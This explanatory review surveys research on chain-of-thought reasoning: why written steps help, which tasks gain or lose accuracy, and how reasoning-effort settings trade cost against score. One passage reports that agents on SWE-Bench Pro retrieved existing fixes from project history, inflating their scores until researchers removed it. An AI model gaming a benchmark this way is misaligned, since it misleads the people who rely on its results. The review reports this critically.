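Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine long lists of rearrangements of five objects. The models solved the task when they wrote out steps, but without steps their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing among five options.

Training on steps gives models more information to learn from, which helps, but it doesn't replace the ability to reuse a written result. To separate the two effects, the researchers had a third group of models predict the running results during training, but never fed those results back in as inputs. These models beat the ones trained only on answers. But on the three tasks thought to be impossible to do in parallel, they did worse than the models that wrote steps, especially when the networks had few layers.

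Feng and colleagues got a similar result with a million training examples per task. Three-layer models trained to write out steps were nearly perfect on arithmetic, equations and two standard programming problems, even when a solution was about 500 tokens long. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, although some had five layers.

The most precise test is in *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trained small transformers to combine a list of rearrangements drawn from a set of 60. Models that wrote the running result after each rearrangement were always correct on lists of up to 128. The researchers then replaced these written chains with filler, random tokens or a fixed template before the models answered. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

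Models that answered directly could follow only the beginning of a long list of rearrangements. Models with two layers could follow about 8, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Each depth had a limit, as the theory predicts, but these limits are larger than the number of layers, so the networks must have done some of the work in parallel.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, the same problem in the form of a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain, the model got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without the chain, it got at most 3%. But it did equally badly on two other versions of the problem that a fixed number of rounds *can* solve. Lack of depth can't explain those failures, so it may not explain the main one either. The model had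 probably never learned to do such an unusual task in one pass.

Even the small models did not learn everything they should be able to compute. Some learned to write only every second running result, or fewer, and their accuracy stayed at chance. A single pass should be able to combine two rearrangements at a time, so these models probably failed because the larger steps were too hard to learn.

### Facts that rarely appear together

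The second explanation is about learning. In 2023, Prystawski, Li and Goodman proposed that reasoning helps because training text is local: it tends to mention closely related things together and distantly related things apart. Suppose many documents link A with B, and many others link B with C, but hardly any mention A and C together. A model then has good estimates of how likely B is given A, and C given B, but a poor estimate of how likely C is given A. If A bears on C only through B, the missing estimate follows from the other two:

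$$p(C \mid A) = \sum_B p(B \mid A)\, p(C \mid B)$$

A model that writes B down before C uses only the estimates it has learned well. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes this as a path through a network of related concepts. The model may follow familiar links that lead away from the answer. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prystawski's group proved that writing intermediate steps can bring a model's output much closer to the true probabilities.

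Karmim and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy, but when they had to answer directly with the birthday of someone's friend, they were right about 1% of the time. If they could write down the friend's name and then recall the birthday, each with 97% accuracy, they would be right about 94% of the time.

The theorems about depth explain little about this case. A question about a friend's birthday always takes two lookups, so it never comes to need more layers than the network has. Training text that combined the facts also raised direct accuracy without any extra layers. Locality can't easily explain the experiments with rearrangements, because researchers generated as much training data as they wanted and nothing kept related items apart. Since neither explanation covers both sets of results, there is good reason to keep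 both.

Jiao and colleagues give a related analysis of prompts that include examples. Examples with bare answers help the model identify the task, they argue, and examples with steps also show it how to divide the task into smaller ones it learned in training. They object that Feng's explanation leaves out the model's uncertainty about which task to do. This objection seems fair for a short prompt to a large model, but it matters much less in Feng's experiments, where each model was trained on a single task.

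### When the theories predict a gain

Two analyses from 2026 examine when written steps should help. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) treats a solution as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. It assumes that a model learns from the examples in its prompt by counting. If the examples give only answers, the model uses its counts to find the final state that most often follows each starting state. If they include the steps, it finds the state that most often comes next after each state, then applies those choices one after another.

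The number of examples the model needs depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the best option and the runner-up. Suppose there are two possible states, and in the examples each step goes the right way 80% of the time. The margin for one step is 0.6. After four steps, the right final state appears only about 56% of the time, because slips accumulate and sometimes cancel out. The margin is now about 0.13. If $\Delta_{\text{step}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ are the two margins, $T$ is the number of steps and every step follows the same rule, the number of examples needed is roughly

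$$n_{\text{direct}} \propto \frac{1}{\Delta_{\text{end}}^2}, \qquad n_{\text{steps}} \propto \frac{1}{T\,\Delta_{\text{step}}^2}$$

This leaves out terms for how often each state appears in the examples. Direct answering needs about 21 times as many examples here because its margin is smaller. Each worked example also shows the same rule four times, which can reduce the number of examples needed by up to another factor of four.

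If every step follows a different rule, the factor $T$ disappears, because seeing one rule teaches the model nothing about the others. Written steps may then bring no gain, though they can still help when the margins for single steps are much larger than the margin at the end. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the largest gains on tasks that repeat one operation, such as a long sum, and on tasks whose examples are noisy. In their tests on artificial data, steps helped more when all the rules were the same, as predicted.

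The model in this theory is a simple counter that needs examples in its prompt, so the results don't carry over directly to zero-shot CoT or to reasoning models. The theory also counts only the examples needed to find the right moves, and doesn't account for mistakes in applying them.

In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) include such slips in their analysis. They describe a chain as a series of smaller questions in which earlier answers determine later questions. To multiply 7 by 26, a model can work out 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and then 140 + 42 = 182. Even if it never saw 7 × 26 in training, it only has to answer kinds of questions that it has seen.

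Let $q^*$ be the last small question when all the earlier answers are right, and $q_f$ the last question that the model actually reaches. Let $f$ give the model's answers, $g$ the correct ones, and $\ell$ the size of an error. Zhang and colleagues show that

$$\text{average error} \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(q_f), f(q^*)\big)}_{\text{cost of a wrong path}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(q^*), g(q^*)\big)}_{\text{error on the right path}}$$

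Suppose the model writes 7 × 2 = 15 and makes no other mistake. Its last question becomes 150 + 42, and it answers 192. The second term is zero, since the model would have answered 140 + 42 correctly, so the whole error of 10 comes from the first term.

Written steps are therefore guaranteed to help on average when the error of direct answering is larger than the sum of these two terms. The second term is small when the last question resembles the training data, which is close to what Prystawski's group proposed. The first depends on how a wrong step affects later ones, and it can stay bounded or grow exponentially with the number of steps. This analysis assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and its two terms are hard to measure for a real LLM. It is more useful for explaining the trade-off in writing out steps than for predicting a score.

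### Dots, counting and repeated questions

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested whether extra forward passes alone were enough to improve accuracy by prompting models to write a row of dots about as long as the calculation would have been. Accuracy was no better than with direct answering. Li and colleagues' theory explains why. Every dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the network's first layer.

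Filler of this kind still gives the network more positions where it can do separate pieces of work, which it can combine in a later layer. But no path from the question to the answer passes through more layers than before, so He and colleagues describe filler as adding width and not depth. Width should help only with work that can be done in parallel. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that models can learn, with special training, to use filler on a narrow algorithmic task.

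More recent models benefit from filler without special training. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's direct score on the fairly easy competition problems described earlier rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin text, and repeated copies of the problem worked about as well. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the model merely treated it as a hint to try harder. Too much filler often lowered the score again.

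Written reasoning raised the same score to 91%, so the gain from filler was only about an eighth as large. Filler seems to help most with arithmetic, and it may help only there, since even the word problems in this set involve a lot of arithmetic.

He and colleagues ran the opposite test, removing the words after reasoning models had written them. They forced each of four open models to answer immediately after its altered chain. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain, even though the correct answer still appeared somewhere in at least a third of the shuffled chains.

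These results show that the final answer depends on what the chain contains. They show less about which steps were needed to reach it, because a finished chain usually states the answer, and a model can copy it even when the sentences are shuffled. When Qwen3-32B was given only the first half of its chains on the 2024 AIME, it got 33% right, and 38% of those halves already contained the answer.

The words in the prompt's worked examples seem to matter less. Li and colleagues point to earlier studies in which examples with *incorrect* steps still improved accuracy. This doesn't conflict with the other results, since such examples can show a model that it should write steps, and it then has to write its own.

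### Rotating one hidden state

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) seems to show that a model can skip most of the words in a chain of thought. The study changed the internal state of two small models just before they answered. Across 25 tasks, the mean accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46% with a direct prompt to 85% with this change, while an ordinary chain of thought reached 69%. The altered model wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 for the chain of thought.

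The researchers had the model answer each question with a chain of thought. For every token in the chain, they saved the hidden state, which is the list of numbers the network holds for that token at a given layer. They copied these states one at a time into a run with the direct prompt, in place of the state from which the model would produce its answer. They labeled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, about 17% of Llama's states were recovering.

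A list of numbers can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. For each question, the researchers averaged the recovering states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones:

$$d = c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-}$$

They then rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state to point along $d$, kept its length the same, and let the model continue normally. On simple questions, the model wrote little more than the answer. On the math problems in GSM8K, it still wrote short calculations, using about 39 tokens instead of 179.

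The 85% can't be compared directly with the 69%, because the labels come from the answer key. The researchers used the key to label which states led to the right answer, and built a separate direction for each question from those labels. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", any state that pushes the model towards "yes" counts as recovering, whether or not it has anything to do with reasoning. The ordinary chain was generated without the answer key. For a fairer comparison, the researchers could have sampled many chains for each question and used the key to pick a correct one.

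The short calculations suggest that the directions contain more than the answer. The method also found the right answer to 64% of the questions that Llama got wrong both with and without a chain, so a chain that ends in a wrong answer can still contain useful information. But the model had to write the full chain before the direction could be built. The hidden states therefore came from hundreds of forward passes in which the model had already worked through the problem, which makes the result compatible with the depth explanation.

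Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to find the direction without a separate chain and labels for each question. They averaged the directions across each task's questions, but accuracy returned to 46%, the same as with the direct prompt. They then trained a predictor to find the direction from the direct prompt alone, which also brought no gain. A hidden state that leads quickly to the right answer exists for most of these questions, but so far they can find it only after the model has written out the steps and somebody has checked the results against the correct answer.

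## How much accuracy do written steps add, and on which tasks?

Written steps add a lot of accuracy on mathematics and other problems that involve manipulating symbols, but usually add little on questions about knowledge or common sense. Gains of 30 to 70 percentage points were common on math word problems until models could solve nearly all of them. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so in 2026 the practical question is usually how much accuracy a higher effort setting adds. On two hard exams, six recent models scored 2 to 25 points higher at the highest reasoning setting tested than at their lowest.

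### The first results

Wei and colleagues compared their few-shot prompts, with and without steps, on GSM8K. LaMDA and PaLM were Google models.

| Model | Parameters | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
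| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Writing out steps doubled or tripled the largest models' scores but slightly lowered those of the smallest. The small models wrote fluent but illogical chains, some of which never reached a final answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method only helps models with around 100 billion parameters or more, although the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM also tripled its score.

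The order of the steps and the answer also mattered. When the examples gave the steps after the answer, the larger LaMDA scored 6.1%, about the same as with no steps.

The gain was much larger on problems that took several steps than on those that took one. On word problems that need a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without written steps, and written steps lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score from 90.9% to 88.8%. On MultiArith, where each problem needs several operations, they raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7%. They also raised PaLM's accuracy at joining the last letters of a two-word name from 8% to almost 100%. On four-word names, PaLM scored 63% with written steps, even though the examples in its prompt had only two words.

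Results outside mathematics were mixed from the start. Written steps raised PaLM's accuracy from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, PaLM gained less than two points and GPT-3 lost six.

Kojima and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompts that contained no examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-3's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompts with eight worked examples scored 48.7%. On CommonsenseQA, adding the phrase lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model wrote that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, and chose "house". The answer key has "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly.

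### Fourteen models and twenty sets of questions

Researchers soon used written steps for almost any task that seemed to involve reasoning. To check whether the results justified this, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that had tested the same model on the same questions with and without steps, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. On average, steps added 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as tracking coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

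They then tested 14 models themselves on 20 sets of questions, using zero-shot prompts that asked either for steps or for an immediate answer.

| Type of question | Examples | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, competition problems | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Knowledge | MMLU, school science | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Soft reasoning | murder mysteries, law-school admission tests | 58.3% | 60.3% |
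| Common sense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8% | 75.7% |

Newer small models also benefit from written steps. The steps raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 18.5% to 85.4%, a larger gain than any Wei and colleagues had measured on models many times its size. The 2022 size threshold therefore seems to have reflected how developers trained models at the time more than size itself.

Written steps produced statistically significant gains in 59 of the 182 comparisons that Sprague and colleagues made on knowledge, soft reasoning and common sense. Accuracy on StrategyQA improved for 10 of the 14 models, perhaps because its questions were designed to need several steps. But MuSiQue's multi-hop questions also need several steps, and accuracy on them showed no overall gain.

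Nearly half of the 59 improvements were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Both mix mathematical subjects with others, so the researchers split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. About 10% of MMLU questions met this condition, and for GPT-4o they accounted for 2.4 of the 4.2 points that steps added overall. Steps therefore added about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest.

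The abstract's statement that as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU comes from these questions describes the high end. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, but it ranged from 10% to 100% across the models, with a median of about 62%. The share is more consistent on MMLU Pro, where about four in ten questions involve an equals sign and these account for roughly 80% or more of the gain in 13 of the 14 models. However, the equals sign is of limited use for deciding when to ask for steps, because it often appears only in the model's response, after the model has already written them.

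### Setting up a problem and carrying it out

Solving a math word problem requires turning it into calculations and then doing them. Sprague and colleagues separated these two stages by having models write a short Python program for each problem as a plan. The model then had to work out the program's result without writing out steps, work through it in written steps, or pass it to a Python interpreter.

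Llama 3.1 70B got 39.1% on GSM8K when it answered directly without a plan, and only 42.2% when it had a plan but still answered directly. Its accuracy rose to 94.7% when it worked through the plan in writing, and running the plan on a computer gave 94.4%. So the model could usually set up the problem, and the written steps mostly helped it do the calculations. This agrees with the explanation based on depth.

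On a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the same model scored 12.8% answering directly, 49.7% working through its plan in steps, and 68.0% using the computer. Written steps are a general-purpose substitute for a calculator, but a real one can do better when available.

### Asking each question 25 times

Most of these scores come from one answer per question. A user who asks the same thing repeatedly may also care whether the answer stays right. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report from the Wharton School, tested this on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They ran each question 25 times under each of three conditions:

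- The direct prompt was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- The step-by-step prompt was "Think step by step."
- The default condition added no instruction and no required format.

Written steps raised the average scores of all five non-reasoning models. The gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the share of questions that a model got right all 25 times rose clearly only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 10.1 points. It hardly changed for GPT-4o and fell for the other three models, by as much as 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

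These results are compatible because a small drop in accuracy per attempt can sharply lower the chance of a perfect record. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt gets all 25 attempts right with probability $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%. At 97% per attempt, this falls to 47%. Occasional errors in the written steps can therefore spoil the perfect record on many easy questions while barely lowering average accuracy, and large improvements on hard questions can more than offset that small drop. Whether the steps helped depends on whether a user needs consistently correct answers or higher average accuracy.

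In the default condition, which gave no instruction, many of the models already wrote out some reasoning. The direct prompt stopped them, so part of the measured gain came from letting them do it again. Adding "Think step by step" to an ordinary question should therefore improve accuracy by less than the measured gain.

For reasoning models, the instruction to think step by step added little. The average rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models use their built-in reasoning even when told to answer directly, so the comparison measures the effect of the added instruction, not the benefit of reasoning itself.

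The instruction also made non-reasoning models take 35% to 600% longer (about 5 to 15 seconds) and reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer (about 10 to 20 seconds).

### Turning up the effort

Comparing effort levels matters more for current models. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at nearly every effort level each one offers, omitting "max" on the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of its price. Each model answered the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME ten times and the GPQA Diamond questions four times. The table gives average accuracy for six of the models. The top level is "xhigh" for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and "max" for the other two, and Kimi K3 has no "none" setting.

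| Model | AIME: none | AIME: low | AIME: top | GPQA: none | GPQA: low | GPQA: top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 96.7% | 64.0% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 97.0% | 72.6% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 82.4% | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 94.3% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 87.9% |
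| Kimi K3 | – | 65.7% | 90.7% | – | 84.2% | 94.3% |

For the three OpenAI models, most of the improvement comes from using any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Terra gains 82 points on AIME when reasoning effort rises from "none" to "low", and 7 more from "low" to "xhigh". Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 gain about 25 points on AIME from the higher levels, so the value of extra reasoning effort depends heavily on the model as well as the task.

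A model set to "none" can still write out steps before it answers. On Claude Sonnet 5, the setting disables the separate thinking stage, but the researchers took the answer from the end of a reply that could be long, so the model could still work through the problem in the reply. This is probably why Sonnet 5 scored almost 80% on a new AIME with "none", more than it scored with "low". GPT-5.6 Terra's 7.3% looks more like the score of a model that answers at once.

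### Tasks gained and tasks lost

The other half of the study used agents, which are models that work on a task over many calls, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks to complete at a computer's command line. The study also used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which require changes to real software. Because of the cost, each agent had one run per task at each level.

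Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but all eight failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

When a model solves a task at a lower reasoning level and fails it at a higher one, that doesn't show that the extra reasoning did harm. If the model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either level, it will succeed at the lower level and fail at the higher one $0.8 \times 0.2$, or 16%, of the time. Across 89 such tasks, chance alone would produce about 14 losses. Sun and colleagues checked this on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs at each level, and found reversals at about the rate expected by chance. The next section covers tasks where the extra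 reasoning does seem to cause the failure.

The gains on SWE-Bench Pro also needed checking. The test's files originally included the history of each software project, and this sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at "xhigh". When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its gain from extra effort disappeared:

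| Model | Original: lowest | Original: top | Corrected: lowest | Corrected: top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

The lowest setting here is "low", which leaves reasoning on. With only 44 tasks, differences of a few points mean little, but the first two models' gains of 16 and 25 points in the original version clearly did not come from better programming alone. Higher effort gave the agents more opportunity both to look for an existing answer and to work one out. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash kept a substantial gain after the correction.

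### What the extra effort costs

To compare costs fairly, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so the extra effort had not improved the result. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 at "low" to $1.24 at "xhigh". The model reasoned more within each call and made about twice as many calls. An agent rereads the growing record of its work at every call, so long runs are expensive even when the model writes little.

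For the same reason, setting reasoning to "none" can cost more than setting it to "low". In one set of agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

The user's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. If that time is worth the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, a Sol run with $1.24 in fees costs $4.62 in total. This assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works, which will often be false.

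### Starting low and trying again

Since many tasks need little effort, a user could start at the lowest level and move to the highest only if the first attempt fails. If $c_L$ and $c_H$ are the average costs of an attempt at low and high effort, and low effort solves a share $s_L$ of the tasks, this policy costs roughly

$$c_L + (1 - s_L)\,c_H$$

per task. It is cheaper than always using high effort when $c_L < s_L c_H$. If low effort costs a third as much and solves 60% of tasks, for example, the policy saves about 27%. The real saving is probably smaller, because tasks that fail at low effort are likely to be the expensive ones.

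Sun and colleagues calculated how this policy would have performed on their existing runs. Compared with always using the highest level, the median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks, but only four cost less. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and its cost fell by 17.4%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose by 88.3%.

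The policy never solved fewer tasks than fixed high effort, but it couldn't have done so. The researchers counted a task as solved if either the low run or the high run had solved it. The policy also gets two attempts where fixed high effort gets one. They addressed this second point with the DeepSWE runs, by comparing it with two attempts at the same level. For GPT-5.6 Sol:

| First attempt, then retry after failure | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
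|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Two attempts at high effort solve the most tasks. Starting at low effort lowers the score by about three points but cuts the cost by more than a third. The strategies ranked in the same order for the four other models in this comparison, though GPT-5.6 Luna lost more than 13 points by starting at low effort.

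The bigger limitation is that something has to detect the failure. Software often comes with tests that can do this, but the experiments on AIME and GPQA used the answer key, which isn't available when the answer is unknown. When a model instead chose its own effort level after reading the task, it did no better overall than random choice.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the apparent benefit of effort can depend on the setting around a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and goal by experimenting. The score takes into account how few actions the player needs.

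ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Between requests, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The costs are for the full run.

| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
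|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising effort from "low" to "max" adds 45 points in the standard harness, but in the adapter no two effort levels differ by more than about 3 points. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter at low effort adds 80 points, far more than any change in effort. Effort may matter more in the standard harness because the model loses its earlier reasoning there and has to work the game out again from its notes. More effort could help it do that or write better notes.

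ARC Prize doesn't explain what the "none" setting turns off. Astra still wrote notes at this setting, so the score doesn't measure how it plays when answering directly, without intermediate steps. In the standard harness, "none" scored twice as high as "low". The adapter raised the score for "none" by 61 points. If "none" produced no hidden reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to keep, so the gain must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation.

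In the adapter, each step up in effort also lowered the cost, which is unusual. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that across a broad collection of tests, Astra's score rose with each effort level, while its cost per task rose from $0.82 at "low" to $3.26 at "max". In a long game, better reasoning may save enough moves to offset its extra cost, but a question that takes only one call offers no such saving.

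### What a fair comparison must hold constant

Small differences in the prompt can create or remove a gain. Kojima and colleagues tested two phrases for drawing out the final answer on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With one phrase, accuracy was 12.7% without steps and 54.8% with them, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the other, accuracy fell slightly, from 54.3% without steps to 52.3% with them. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the 12.7% score probably means that the model often failed to say yes or no, a formatting problem that either adding steps or changing the phrase could fix.

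The wording of worked examples can also affect accuracy. Wei and colleagues had three people write steps for the same examples, and LaMDA's accuracy at tracking coin flips varied from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the steps. Sprague and colleagues found much smaller differences between four step-by-step prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

Scores also depend on the number of samples. A model that is right 30% of the time has a 97% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so a score that accepts any correct attempt isn't comparable to one that averages all attempts. Taking a vote over several chains, which a later section explains, raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1% with the same prompt. Anyone who compared that 70.1% with the score for a single direct answer would credit the written steps with a gain that came partly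 from the vote.

The token budget is the hardest of the three to equalize, because models can use different numbers of tokens at the same named effort level. At "max", GPT-6 Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. Limits on cost and time also affect the levels differently, because they can turn a success at high effort into a failure regardless of the quality of the reasoning. SWE-Bench Pro counts a correct solution as a failure if the run cost more than $5, and Terminal-Bench stops a run after a set time.

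Sprague and colleagues argue that comparisons should give direct answering as much computation as a chain of thought, for example by combining the answers to several different prompts. The 0.7-point advantage they found for chain of thought outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic could easily disappear in such a comparison. The advantage on mathematics would probably remain, because Llama 3.1 8B answers fewer than one in five GSM8K problems correctly without steps, and a vote among its direct answers can't help when the most common answer is wrong.

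## When do written steps make answers worse?

Written steps can lower accuracy when a task is easier to learn from examples than from rules, when the prompt contains tempting but irrelevant material, and when a model keeps going after it has found the right answer. They also tend to fail on problems unlike those in training and on problems with very long solutions. Sun and colleagues saw losses at higher effort that were about what chance would produce, but in the cases below, the reasoning itself seems to be the cause.

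When a chain of thought leads to a wrong answer, often every equation in it is true. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) sorted 1,068 failed chains on math word problems and found no false equations in 67.1% of them. In one of these, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never called for, and then made no further mistakes.

### Learning by example and learning by rule

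Psychologists have found tasks that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave models versions of six of these tasks. They expected a chain of thought to hurt performance only where the reason people fail also applies to models. They thought this was true of the first three tasks in this table, which shows results for GPT-4o.

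| Task | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a string of letters obeys a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Matching a photograph of a face to one of five others | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels for ten vehicles (rounds needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Judging whether two statements contradict each other | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging how much water two tilted cups need | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments (clearest cases) | 80% | 87% |

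In the grammar task, hidden rules determine which letters may follow which. The model sees some strings that obey the rules and has to judge whether new ones do too. People become fairly good at this through exposure without being able to state the rules, and they do worse when they try to state them. Most models, though not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also did worse with a chain of thought. On a subset of the problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. Letting GPT-4o explore several branches of reasoning helped little, raising its score from 62.5% to 64.6%.

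The vehicle task shows most clearly how written steps can make answers worse. One feature predicts a vehicle's label 80% of the time, while color, which is different for every vehicle, identifies each one exactly. The model guesses all ten labels, gets feedback, and repeats the list up to 15 times. When GPT-4o answered directly, it typically got all ten right by the second or third round. With written reasoning, it reached about eight out of ten and stayed there, which is roughly the score from following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. Written reasoning seems to have led the model to rely on a sensible general rule, even though the correct labels were already in the conversation and it only had to look them up by color.

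Faces are hard to describe precisely in words. All six models tested scored lower when they tried to, although one model's drop could easily have been due to chance.

The models did not follow the human pattern on the other three tasks. People who explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at spotting the contradiction, but GPT-4o was guessing when it answered directly, so it had little accuracy to lose and much to gain from working through the logic. On the cup task, where people do better by imagining the movement, written steps made no significant difference to any model. People choose badly between apartments after long deliberation because they can't remember dozens of details, but the models had every detail in their prompts, and most improved with written steps.

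This makes the human research useful for finding tasks where written steps may do harm, but a weak guide on its own, because somebody still has to judge whether a human limitation also applies to models. Liu, Geng and colleagues also concede that their adaptations of the last three tasks may have removed whatever causes the harm in people. *BrainBench* (2026) found similarly uneven results when newer models answered common-sense questions. Extended thinking helped when a question depended on what somebody meant socially, but on some questions about everyday physics it led the model to abandon a correct first answer.

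### Reasoning about the wrong things

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One type begins with "You have an apple and an orange", includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then asks how many fruits you have, to which the answer is always 2.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the first setup, they requested a length, using phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget. In the second, they requested no particular length, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The first setup gives better evidence that longer reasoning causes worse answers, since a response in the second may be long because the model was already failing to solve the problem.

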